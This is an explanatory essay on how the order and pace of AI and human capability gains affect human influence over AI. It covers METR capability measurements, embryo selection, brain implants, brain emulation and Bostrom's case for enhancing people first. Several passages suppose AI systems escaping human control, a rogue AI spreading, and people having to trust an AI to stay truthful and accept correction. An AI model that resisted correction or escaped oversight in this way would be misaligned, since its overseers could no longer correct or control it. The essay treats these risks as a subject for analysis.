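# How the Order and Pace of AI and Human Capability Gains Affect Human Influence

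## What order, pace and human influence mean

The order and pace of capability gains is a topic in AI strategy, the study of how the transition to advanced AI might unfold and what people can do about it. Order refers to whether AI systems will pull far ahead of people before people have become more capable themselves. Pace refers to how fast the change will come. Both matter because they might affect human influence, the degree to which outcomes depend on what people want and decide, including their ability to correct mistakes.

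Suppose a company asks a medicines regulator to approve a new drug for which AI systems picked the biological target, designed the molecule, planned the trials and wrote the analysis. If the regulator's reviewers can follow the work, they can find a weak assumption in the trial design, send the application back and approve a better version next year. If they can't, they approve the drug based on the company's record or another AI system's summary. They have the same legal authority in both cases, but their judgment affects the outcome far more when they can follow the work.

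A small real version of this took place in November 2026. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked AI models to design new evaluations of AI and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays coverage by MIT Technology Review. The researchers seem to have been comfortably more skilled at this task than the models. It is much less clear how reviewers like them will fare as the submissions improve, and whether it helps if the reviewers improve too.

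### Order and pace

Order means whether AI systems or humans reach their decisive threshold first. In the regulator's case, AI systems reach theirs when they can produce a complete and plausible application without human researchers. Reviewers reach theirs when they can find the serious faults in such applications. If the AI systems get there well before the reviewers, there will be a period when reviewers can't find those faults, with no guarantee that they will catch up.

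*AI-first development* is a path on which AI passes human capability in the decisive fields before human capability has risen much. *Co-development* is a path on which human capability rises along with AI's, so that people keep contributing to the work and judging it. *Human-first development* is a path on which people are substantially enhanced, or run as emulations on computers, before anyone builds advanced AI. The *capability gap* is the difference between what AI can do and what the people dealing with it can do. Co-development allows a gap, as long as it is small enough that human contributions still improve the work and human objections are still usually about real problems.

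*Cyborg Periods*, a 2023 essay from the ACS research group, identifies research, human coordination, persuasion, cultural evolution and long-range strategic planning as decisive fields, because capability in them brings large increases in power. The essay also argues against speaking of a single AI transition, because each field has its own, often with a middle period when human-AI teams outperform both people and AI alone, and the world looks very different depending on which fields go first. A claim about order therefore has to specify the field. For example, a regulator might be well ahead of AI in judging whether a drug trial addressed a sensible question, but far behind in checking the simulation used to choose the molecule.

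Pace is the rate of AI gains relative to the time people need to respond, so AI's rate of improvement alone does not determine it. Suppose an agency needs eighteen months to notice a new kind of application, retrain its reviewers and change its procedures. If the relevant measure of AI capability doubles every 3.6 months, it will be 32 times higher by the time the agency has responded. If it doubles every three years, it will be about 40 per cent higher. In the fast case, cutting the response time to nine months would help the agency as much as halving the speed of AI progress. With either change, AI capability would grow a little under sixfold during each response.

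*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses a thought experiment to argue that the ratio matters more than the raw speed. If every historical process sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner, with the same outcome. But technology can speed up while human thought, learning and institutional schedules do not. The paper compares this to living through the technological change of 1925 to 2025 with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

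Order and pace can vary separately. The table puts the same regulator on four different paths.

| | AI-first development | Co-development |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | AI takes over drug research across twenty-five years. The agency keeps its old training and doesn't replace its specialists as they retire. It had time to adapt and didn't use it, and reviewers now sign what they can't follow. | AI takes on the same work across twenty-five years. The agency retrains its staff and rebuilds its tools with each generation of AI. Reviewers still find faults and have months to argue about them. |
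| **Fast** | AI goes from drafting paragraphs to producing whole applications in two years. Reviewers who trained on the old kind approve on the basis of AI-written summaries. | The same change takes two years, but reviewers practise on each new system before it reaches the companies and get checking tools of equal strength. They follow the applications, with days for decisions that used to take months. |

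A slow transition does not protect people by itself. The extra time helps if they use it to get better at the work, or at least to build institutions that can cope if they don't. Understanding the work also has limits, because reviewers on the fast co-development path can understand everything in front of them and still have no chance to see how one approval turned out before making the next.

That path may also be very hard to reach. People take time to learn, so fast AI gains push towards AI-first development. Order and pace can be defined separately, but they are linked in practice, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. If overseers failed to keep up with a fast-moving technology in some historical case, that case alone doesn't show whether a slower technology would have helped or whether the overseers would have needed to improve anyway.

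### Human capability with and without tools

"Human capability" can mean what individuals do unaided, what they do with AI tools, or what institutions do. Douglas Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) drew a version of this distinction, separating processes that a person carries out entirely in body and mind, processes that an artifact carries out without human intervention, and composites of the two. A person can plan and compose a short memo in their head, but a complicated one takes pencil, paper and several drafts, so writing it is composite nearly throughout. Engelbart also noted that anyone who functions well in modern society is already considerably augmented by language, tools and training, so "unaided" can only sensibly mean unaided by AI.

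Better performance with a tool can hide deskilling, the loss of people's ability to do the work without it. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 of every 100 serious errors alone and 85 with an AI checker. Three years later, the checker has improved and the pair catches 92, but the reviewer, now out of practice, would catch only 40 alone. The agency's records show the rise from 85 to 92 but not the fall from 60 to 40, because nobody works alone any more and nobody measures how well reviewers would do without the checker. The loss does no harm on an ordinary day, but it matters a great deal when the checker breaks down, when it has the same blind spot as the system that wrote the application, or when the reviewer has to judge the checker itself.

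Self-reported productivity gains can rise because the AI tool improves or because people get worse at working without it. Staff at the AI company Anthropic who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it should be treated with caution, but even an exact ratio of aided to unaided work would not distinguish between the two causes.

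An institution's capability differs from that of its members. A regulator can judge an application that no single reviewer fully understands, provided that someone understands each part and the procedure puts the parts together. It can also do less than its members could, for reasons that better tools for each member would not fix. A reviewer may see a fault and have no channel for reporting it, and a committee that meets quarterly will struggle with applications that arrive weekly.

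### The parts of human influence

Human influence consists of leverage, understanding and the power to correct. Leverage is people's ability to withhold things from AI systems or their controllers, or to impose losses on them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) builds a bargaining model on these two sources of leverage. The regulator has leverage as long as the company needs its approval to sell the drug.

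Understanding is the ability to tell what an AI system has done, where it might be wrong and whether the result is what people wanted. It takes both capability and access, because more skill can't make up for missing evidence. In November 2026, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic, after 11 weeks with the company's internal data. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most convincing, and that METR admitted readers would have to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

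The power to correct is the ability to stop, reverse or change a course of action once it looks wrong. It depends as much on whether an alternative still exists as on law. A regulator can withdraw a drug, but that does little good if every hospital has stopped stocking the older treatment and the last factory that made it has closed.

People can have understanding, leverage or the power to correct AI systems without having the other two. An agency with a veto but no understanding can approve or refuse only blindly. Engineers may understand a fault perfectly but have no way to switch the system off. Workers whose labour an AI-run industry needs could bargain for high pay without knowing what the industry is building. This matters for the claim that people keep their influence if they grow more capable, because greater capability most directly improves understanding. It adds to leverage only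 if AI systems or their controllers need what capable people supply, and it adds to the power to correct only where the off-switch and the alternatives still work.

Some gains in a person's capabilities might even reduce that person's influence. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) reports that well-informed people disagree about brain-computer interfaces for roughly this reason. Such a device may amplify its user's thinking and put people on a more equal footing with AI, but it may also give a company or a government a way to influence or dominate the user.

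Influence is different from welfare. In Mohseni's model, people's payoff rises with their share of resources, and they do well if they end up better off than they were before AI, regardless of who makes the decisions. An AI population that cares enough about people can keep them better off even after they have lost all leverage. Mohseni's biological comparison is domestication, in which one partner gains substantial influence over the reproduction and care of the other. A dairy cow, for example, can have food, shelter and a vet while having almost no say over her life.

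Whether people would be rich under AI-first development is therefore a separate question from whether they would have influence, and losing control would not necessarily make them miserable. It is reasonable to ask how much influence is worth to people who already have everything they need. Part of its value is that it protects their welfare, since people without influence would have no way to restore what they were provided if the provision ever failed.

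Human influence can also be unevenly distributed among people. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the other party to the bargain is the people who control it. Influence could therefore remain entirely human but belong to only a few hundred people.

### Origins of the question

The idea of a temporary partnership between people and computers predates most of the technology. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) described a close coupling in which people would set goals, form hypotheses, choose criteria and evaluate results, while computers did the routine work in between. He had logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, which meant finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He proposed handing this preparatory work to computers.

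Licklider did not expect the partnership between humans and computers to last. He was willing to concede that machines would eventually dominate in thinking, and he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that they would not be able to do much military problem-solving alone until 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". He expected humans to set the goals, but only committed to this "at least in the early years".

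Licklider also saw how people could remain in a system without directing it. He observed that the operators who remained in some large automated systems of the 1950s mostly did whatever had proved infeasible to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". Similarly, under what looks like co-development, people might contribute to AI-led research for decades as the cheapest available labor, without directing it.

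Engelbart was more interested in how people and tools improve each other. He imagined a writing machine that could copy passages from old drafts. Redrafting becomes easier, so the writer adopts more complicated ways of working, which make further tools worth having. A change in one capability spreads up and down through all the others. The Doug Engelbart Institute calls this the co-evolution of a "Human System" of practices and customs with a "Tool System" of artifacts. Engelbart thought it would go slowly if left to the market and that deliberate research could speed it up a lot. Advocates of co-development now hope for something similar. However, he assumed that the executive part of work, choosing which step comes next and when, would rely on human habit, strategy and intuition. AI systems that plan and finish long tasks by themselves take over some of that work too.

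The philosopher Nick Bostrom later raised the question of sequence explicitly, in a 2002 passage that Nielsen quotes. He wrote that people can affect how fast technologies develop and potentially in what order, and he proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up some technologies and slowing others. He wanted superintelligence early because it could help against other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, and he also wanted vigorous work on augmenting human intelligence.

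### The capability gap in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI capability is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for software tasks: about 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

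METR updated the series on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about one work week. It puts the doubling time for task length at roughly 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase a year if it continues.

These estimates are less certain than they look. To measure a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. Its 12-hour estimate therefore has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In a March 2026 note, METR (2026) said that uncertainty about how long the tasks take people may also have inflated the figures for the strongest models. One correction would lower them by about 30 per cent, and METR could not rule out a reduction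 of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. The November suite includes much longer tasks, which should ease the problem for a while, but the title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describes AI R&D-relevant model capabilities as both "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

A second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express reports that METR found, using Anthropic's in-house version of the index, that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's broader estimate is that AI progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as a year earlier, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80 per cent of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Even at this pace,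 human researchers still control the research and use the models mainly as assistants.

There is a serious case that benchmarks exaggerate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that the models manage far shorter tasks in real work. The length of tasks that models could complete at an 80 per cent success rate in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The comparison includes little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable detail and is the company where METR found the acceleration.

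METR's November results suggest that the gap between models and people varies by task. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful outputs, works well where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to appear. The models produced evaluation designs that METR's staff rejected, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A regulator facing today's systems would therefore probably fall behind first on the code behind an application, and keep its advantage longest on whether the trial was worth running. As the gap closed, the regulator's refusals would also become harder to interpret, since a reviewer may mark a design useless either because it is bad or because they can't follow it.

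## How quickly human capability can be raised

Co-development and human-first development both require people to improve in the time available. A regulator that wants better reviewers can train the ones it has. In principle, it might one day also hire people with brain implants, people whose parents picked their embryo for intelligence, or people emulated on a computer. These routes differ greatly in how much they could add and even more in how long they take, and some of the largest gains would go to people who don't exist yet.

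### Embryo selection

Embryo selection is done as part of ordinary IVF. A clinic fertilises several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. Software adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants into a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as performance on intelligence tests. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score to be implanted. Selection uses the genetic differences that arise by chance between siblings and does not alter any DNA.

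The average gain over an embryo picked at random is

gain = i(n) × s

where s is the standard deviation of the predicted scores among sibling embryos, in IQ points, and i(n) is the number of standard deviations by which the best of n random draws from a bell curve beats the average, in expectation. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand, so going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain.

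*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) sets s at 7.5 IQ points, which gives a gain of about 4 points for the best of two embryos and about 24 for the best of a thousand, though no IVF cycle yields that many. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, calls 7.5 a conservative figure for how much siblings differ, but it is generous for the differences a score can detect. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population, so even a flawless score would have a spread of 7.5 only if common genetic variants explained half of the variance in IQ and half of that lay within families. The estimates also assume that every embryo would survive to birth and that parents would select only for a high score.

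Real scores are much weaker, though they are improving. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that a 2019 study in *Cell* put the average gain at about 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten. In September 2026 the startup Nucleus Genomics advertised a model that could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Those 14 points are the gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos, and the company's whitepaper puts the gain over an average embryo at about 7. The table applies the formula to all three levels of accuracy.

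| Spread of predicted scores, s | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 points (Shulman and Bostrom's assumption) | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 24.3 |
| 4.65 points (what Nucleus' figures imply) | 2.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.1 |
| 2.1 points (roughly the 2019 study) | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 6.8 |

There are some reasons to take Nucleus' figures seriously. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains that many polygenic scores partly measure social circumstances, because genetically similar people tend to live in similar places. Comparing siblings removes much of this problem, and Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 of them. It reports that the score accounts for about 19 per cent of the differences in ability between siblings. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an independent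 and highly critical paper, still uses a simulation to put the upper bound at about 6 IQ points when choosing from ten embryos. It compares this with a difference of about 8 points when the same person takes an IQ test twice.

But the 19 per cent has been corrected for the test's unreliability, the "IQ" is a score on one verbal and numerical reasoning test, and the siblings were all of European ancestry. The US advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus had not shown that it could identify the highest-IQ embryo in a group, and the company said it would appeal. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine's committees concluded that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening at all. Children whose parents used the 2026 model are years away from taking a test that could show whether its predictions were right.

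Most couples can't choose among ten embryos. Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026) reports that many get two or three viable ones per cycle, and the best of these may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the science of 2016–17, estimated that using the best genetic score then available to choose among ten embryos would gain about 3 IQ points. When it modelled egg counts and losses in two groups of IVF patients, the gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

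A small average gain could still matter if influence over AI depends on a few exceptional people. Raising a group's average IQ by 7 points roughly quadruples the share above 145, from about 1.4 to 5.7 per thousand. But according to Exame, only 2.8 per cent of American babies are born through IVF. If all of them came from the best of ten embryos, and their parents were otherwise typical, that generation of Americans would have about 9 per cent more people above 145. That would be worthwhile, but it wouldn't enable a regulator to follow AI work that it can't follow now.

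Larger genetic gains would need more embryos or several rounds of selection. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom imagined each round taking six months or less, which would allow many generations before anyone was born. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* suggests that a dozen rounds might raise a trait by many standard deviations. Scientists cannot yet make working human eggs and sperm from stem cells. *Iterated embryo selection* cites forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus who expect the first birth from such cells in the 2030s. Repeated rounds would be harder to achieve than one birth.

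### Gene editing in embryos and adults

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm cell, and the resulting child can pass the change on. Unlike selection, it doesn't depend on having many embryos, but it requires knowing which variants cause a difference. A polygenic score can predict well using a variant that has no effect itself but is usually inherited with a nearby one that does. Editing only the variant without an effect would achieve nothing. Each useful edit would also add very little and carry some risk of damage elsewhere in the genome.

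According to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the methods of its time could make only a few edits per embryo, whereas intelligence involves thousands of variants. The embryo editing seen so far has been on that smaller scale. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins after editing a single gene to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. His experiment gave no information about raising intelligence.

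Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, which makes it the most attractive genetic route if it works. The editor would have to reach a large share of the brain's neurons and make many changes in each. Existing treatments mostly correct one gene in blood or liver cells, which are far easier to reach. A commenter on McCaleb's *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 post about enhancing people before AI takes over, points out that many of the relevant genes act while the brain is developing, so changing them in adulthood may be too late. No human trial seems to have tried to raise a healthy adult's intelligence this way, so any estimate of the gain is guesswork.

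### Waiting for children to grow up

A child born in 2028 will turn 25 in 2053. Most people could not review a drug application or do independent research much before that age, and few run an agency at 25.

Extending METR's 3.6-month doubling time for software tasks to 2053 does not give a credible forecast, since it would mean about 87 doublings and a multiple with 27 digits. It is more useful to estimate when the length of tasks AI can do will have grown a hundredfold, from tasks that take a person one work week to tasks that take about two years. At the present rate, this would happen around the end of 2028, when the child is a baby. If the doubling time were one year, the child would be about five, and if it were two years, about twelve. The doubling time would have to stretch to four years for AI to take until 2053.

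So even if the trend slowed by a factor of thirteen, embryo selection would only tie on this measure. Naam's workplace data make the longer doubling times more believable. AI could also stall for some other reason, or governments could stop it, and then the genetic routes could matter a great deal. The abstract of Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* predicts "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years, with larger ones building up over generations, but this forecast was not about a race with AI.

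### Brain-computer interfaces

An implant could help someone who is already an adult. Neuralink makes the best-known one. According to *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026), a surgical robot inserts flexible threads of electrodes into the brain, and an implant in the skull records the activity of neurons around the threads. Software then translates the activity that accompanies an intended movement into commands for a computer.

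Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), an enthusiast site's compilation of Neuralink's own figures, reports that several participants with paralysis have reached 8 to 10 bits per second, the same range as able-bodied people using a mouse. One passed 10 bits per second in his first week. Participants have also typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements linked to letters.

Other groups have gone further with speech. In 2023, teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, decoded the attempted speech of paralysed volunteers at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of normal conversation. *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials* (Moran, 2026) reports that people now use speech implants at home too. The company Synchron avoids open brain surgery by threading its electrodes through a blood vessel, but they pick up a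 coarser signal.

The standard of comparison in all this work is what an ordinary person can do with a mouse, a keyboard or their voice. Matching it changes the life of someone who can't move, but it adds no new ability for a healthy drug reviewer, who can already use all three.

Musk expects much more. He believes humans and machines will become one, Vance reports in *The Merge*, a profile of Neuralink's first patient. His argument is largely that people take in information quickly but put it out slowly, through thumbs and speech, and that a fast enough connection would let them merge with AI and keep pace with it. McCaleb also calls brain-computer interfaces a step towards augmenting the mind and thinks far more people should work on them.

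Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Connecting a brain to a computer doesn't by itself make the brain think better or faster. Screens already carry text from the internet into the brain, and the visual system absorbs it well. To beat reading, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into a person's existing beliefs and skills, and nobody yet knows how the brain stores those. They also doubt that such an implant would be enough to keep pace with AI. Even if a person could absorb experiences from the internet and run ten computers at once, an AI could do the same far faster with a million.

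I find nothing in the trials that answers the first of these points.

The decoders read out what a person already intends to do, but a reviewer's hard work comes before that. If she spends a tenth of her day typing and clicking, an implant that made both instantaneous would save her that time without changing her judgment of the trial design. Licklider found that most of his "thinking" time went on preparatory work, but ordinary computers took over much of that work without implants, so his finding gives little support to Musk's case.

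A more ambitious implant might let an AI do part of the thinking. This would raise what the person can do with AI assistance, perhaps enormously. But as AI improved and the brain stayed much the same, the AI would supply a growing share of the pair's ability. The commenter who raised the point about brain development expects such pairs to keep up for a few weeks or months at most before becoming "basically AI systems".

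Medical testing is also slow. Neuralink implanted its first patient in January 2024 and had more than 30 participants by November 2026. That month it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a pivotal trial, the large late-stage study that a company needs before it can seek approval to sell a device. Silverman notes that the company gave no date for finishing the trial. Implanting healthy people would require separate evidence that the benefits justified brain surgery, and nobody has yet shown a cognitive benefit.

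### Whole brain emulation

Brain emulation would avoid the limits of the biological brain. Researchers would preserve a brain, image it finely enough to see individual synapses, trace its connectome (the full wiring diagram), work out how each cell and connection behaves, and run the result on a computer. A working emulation could run faster on faster hardware, and its operators could copy it. An agency with one excellent emulated reviewer could have a thousand the same day if it could pay for the computers.

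Existing brain maps are far smaller than a map of a whole human brain would be. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with roughly 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses, in less than a millionth of the volume of a human brain.

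Simulations have reached the size of a human brain, but they don't reproduce any particular person's brain. A 2024 project led from Fudan University simulated up to 86 billion simplified neurons, using MRI scans to estimate how brain regions connect. MRI can't see individual synapses, so a model built this way leaves out most of what distinguishes one person's memories and skills from another's. Another 2024 model used the fly's real wiring with very simple neurons, and correctly predicted which cells respond to sugar and trigger feeding. This is encouraging for the method, though predicting one circuit is far from reproducing a whole fly. Even for the worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons biologists mapped in 1986, no simulation yet reproduces everything the animal does.

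Emulation will therefore probably take a long time to develop, though how long is unknown, and would then raise human capability very quickly. Embryo selection would raise it only modestly, after a known delay. Even with heavy funding, emulation might not arrive before advanced AI, because partial knowledge of how the brain computes might help AI developers first.

### Training and education

Training is the only route that can change what today's reviewers do next year. Education can also raise general ability. A 2018 meta-analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found that each additional year of schooling raised measured intelligence by about 1 to 5 IQ points, which is in the same range as the gain from choosing the best of five embryos. Schooling can benefit anyone able to attend, without the 25-year wait for selected embryos to become working adults.

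AI tools might improve on this by giving every reviewer a patient tutor, practice applications with planted faults, and immediate comments on what they missed. But the tools can also do the work for the learner, and experiments have had mixed results on whether people then learn more or less. People can perform much better within weeks while using a tool, but their unaided ability improves more slowly because it depends on practice, memory and sleep. Even with a perfect tutor, a specialist would still need years to learn to judge how trials go wrong.

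Training also works only within the existing range of human ability. It could bring more reviewers up to the level of the best ones, which would be a real improvement for most agencies. But if AI systems pass the best reviewers in the world, no known curriculum would let people catch up. Until then, training can lengthen the period in which reviewers' judgment still improves the work.

### Using early AI to upgrade people

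McCaleb proposes using AI to shorten these delays. In 2023 he estimated, with wide error bars, that people would need about 15 years to upgrade themselves but would lose control of AI in about six. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability, in three or four years, and the loss of control two or three years after that. On those estimates, the upgrade would come about nine years too late. He hoped that AI tools would speed up the science, or that an AGI would stay aligned long enough to finish it.

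By his figures, if the main help came from AGI after three and a half years, people would have about two and a half years to do the remaining 11.5 years of work, so the research would have to go 4.6 times as fast. Some of the research can't be sped up that much. If safety trials and follow-up took three years however clever the researchers were, the work would miss the deadline even if everything else were instantaneous. Embryo selection and germline editing can't meet this schedule either, because AI can't make children grow up faster.

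Other commenters thought even 15 years was far too optimistic. One gave it essentially no chance, arguing that a method that already worked on chimpanzees would still need about that long to be adapted for humans, pass ethical review and be tested on people. Another, who had left a neuroscience PhD partly because of the obstacles to research on healthy people, thought extending the period of control would be easier than speeding up the research. The case for AI help is strongest for emulation, where much of the work is tracing images and fitting models. FlyWire already used software to trace neurons, and people corrected its mistakes.

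Whether people stay in charge while using AI to raise human capability depends partly on the kind of AI they use. They can check a tracing program against the images and discard it if it fails. If an AGI designed a brain implant or a set of gene edits, unenhanced people might not be able to judge the design, and the upgrade would alter the minds they would later use to judge it. The upgrade would also come after AI had moved ahead. In the meantime, people would depend on the AI to be aligned, to be truthful about the upgrade and to accept correction from the people it had improved. If they could count on all that, they would have much less urgent need of the upgrade to keep control, though they might still want it for other reasons.

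## Enhancing or emulating human minds before building advanced AI

If people upgrade themselves only after AI has moved ahead, they have to trust the AI in the meantime. The obvious alternative is to upgrade people first, so that smarter or faster people can decide whether and how to build advanced AI. Chapter 14 of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known analysis of this idea. Bostrom tentatively supported enhancing people biologically but was much less sure about emulating human minds.

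Bostrom's argument starts from the premise that if two dangerous technologies will both arrive eventually, it is better to begin with the one that makes the other safer. He therefore wanted superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, to come before advanced nanotechnology. Superintelligence would make nanotechnology safer, but nanotechnology would not make superintelligence safer, so a world that gets superintelligence first faces one danger instead of two.

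Advocates of human-first development want to enhance or emulate human minds before building advanced AI, because enhanced or emulated researchers might make AI safer to build. But a well-built superintelligence could also make enhancement and emulation safer. The rule of first developing technologies that make others safer therefore can't determine which should come first until someone estimates how much safer each would make the other.

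### Smarter people would also speed up AI

Smarter researchers would be more likely to solve the problems of AI safety, but they would probably also build advanced AI sooner. Bostrom argued that the earlier date need not be harmful in itself. Suppose AI researchers are 100 steps from advanced AI and complete 5 a year, while safety researchers complete 2 a year. Advanced AI arrives in twenty years, after 40 steps of safety work. If enhancement doubles both rates, AI arrives in ten years, after the same 40 steps. If enhancement doubles the rate of AI research and triples that of safety research, AI arrives after 60 steps of safety work. If it triples the rate of AI research and only doubles that of safety research, AI arrives after about 27.

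Bostrom had two reasons to expect enhancement to help safety work more than AI research. First, AI research can advance by trial and error, whereas controlling a superintelligence takes foresight and theory, because nobody can practise on one beforehand. Second, more capable people would be more likely to notice that the problem needed solving. Even if the same 40 steps had been completed, more capable people in charge when superintelligence arrived would be better at using the results and improvising whatever was missing.

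This works for problems people can solve by thinking, but some problems require experience. Bostrom imagined a future weapon that gave every later war a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. People might need generations to learn to avoid war, and faster research would only bring the weapon sooner. Keeping AI under human influence probably also depends partly on experience, since regulators learn which of their procedures are bad partly by watching them fail.

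The blogger tsvibt (2025) gives a short defence of human intelligence amplification (HIA) in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. Making everyone less intelligent would presumably not reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level happened to be the safest, so more intelligence would probably help. The sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects reasons for doubt, including a reply to this argument. Institutions, such as those that regulate dangerous technology, have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change could disrupt them even if a higher level of intelligence would be better in the long run.

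The sequel also gives reasons to doubt that safety would gain more than AI development. AI developers have many experiments to run at once and can combine one new method with many existing ones. Alignment researchers have fewer useful experiments, and each must understand a long list of failed approaches before starting. Many fairly clever people would therefore mostly speed up AI, while alignment would benefit mainly from a few extraordinary people.

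If embryo selection raised average IQ by 7 points, the share of people above 130 would nearly triple, the share above 145 would quadruple, and the share above 160 would grow to about six and a half times its current size, though only from about 3 people in 100,000 to about 20.

It is also unclear what those people would choose to work on. AI companies offer money and status, and already attract talented people despite years of warnings. Brilliance helps less with regulation, since much of that work is patient explanation and waiting for busy legislators. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* adds that, by a rough and disputed estimate, millions of people already have IQs above 145, and almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. This counts somewhat against Bostrom's claim that capable people would see the need, though it may mostly reflect which jobs exist. It has little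 bearing on his claim that exceptional ability is valuable in the work itself.

### Emulations as safer minds

People have long experience with human minds but none with superintelligent ones. Eth (2017) argues in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that psychologists and psychiatrists could help screen emulations for antisocial tendencies, and that minor copying errors might not matter because brains tolerate small disturbances. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* suggests that emulations could be easier to interpret than other human-level AI.

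Bostrom found this plausible for an unmodified emulation. But people could know what a person can do without knowing how that person will respond to changes meant to make them smarter. Careful engineers might also design an AI to be understandable from the start, whereas the brain wasn't designed to be understood. And an emulation's owners would have strong commercial reasons to start modifying it immediately.

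Emulations might also inherit human values, so that an emulation of a kind person would be kind. However, a company could sell an emulation that was good at accounting long before it could make one accurate enough to preserve the original's conscience. Even a perfect copy would only be as trustworthy as the original would be if given vastly greater speed and a chance at enormous power, which no interview can test.

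Eth expects early emulations to be more ethical than average, because more people would want to upload someone much better than themselves than someone much worse. He concedes that the market might select for other traits. In Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which Eth draws on, emulations become cheaper than human workers and employers copy the most profitable ones. Hanson expects most of them to be patient, careful and law-abiding, which would help with AI safety. But they would live in a fiercely competitive economy, where companies might treat safety work as nonessential.

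The largest potential benefit is a smaller capability gap when AI arrives. Bostrom imagined a project with a six-month lead whose emulations ran 100,000 times as fast as biological brains, giving them 50,000 years of subjective time to work on AI safety before their rivals caught up. That assumes plentiful computers, problems that can be solved by thinking, without slow experiments, and minds that stay sane and cooperative for that long. Even a tenfold speed-up would give them five subjective years, though.

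Digital people could also check an AI's decisions far faster than a biological reviewer, and probably more cheaply. They would have good reason to demand well-policed data centres, since criminals could copy them or trap them inside private servers. That policing would also make it harder for a rogue AI to spread.

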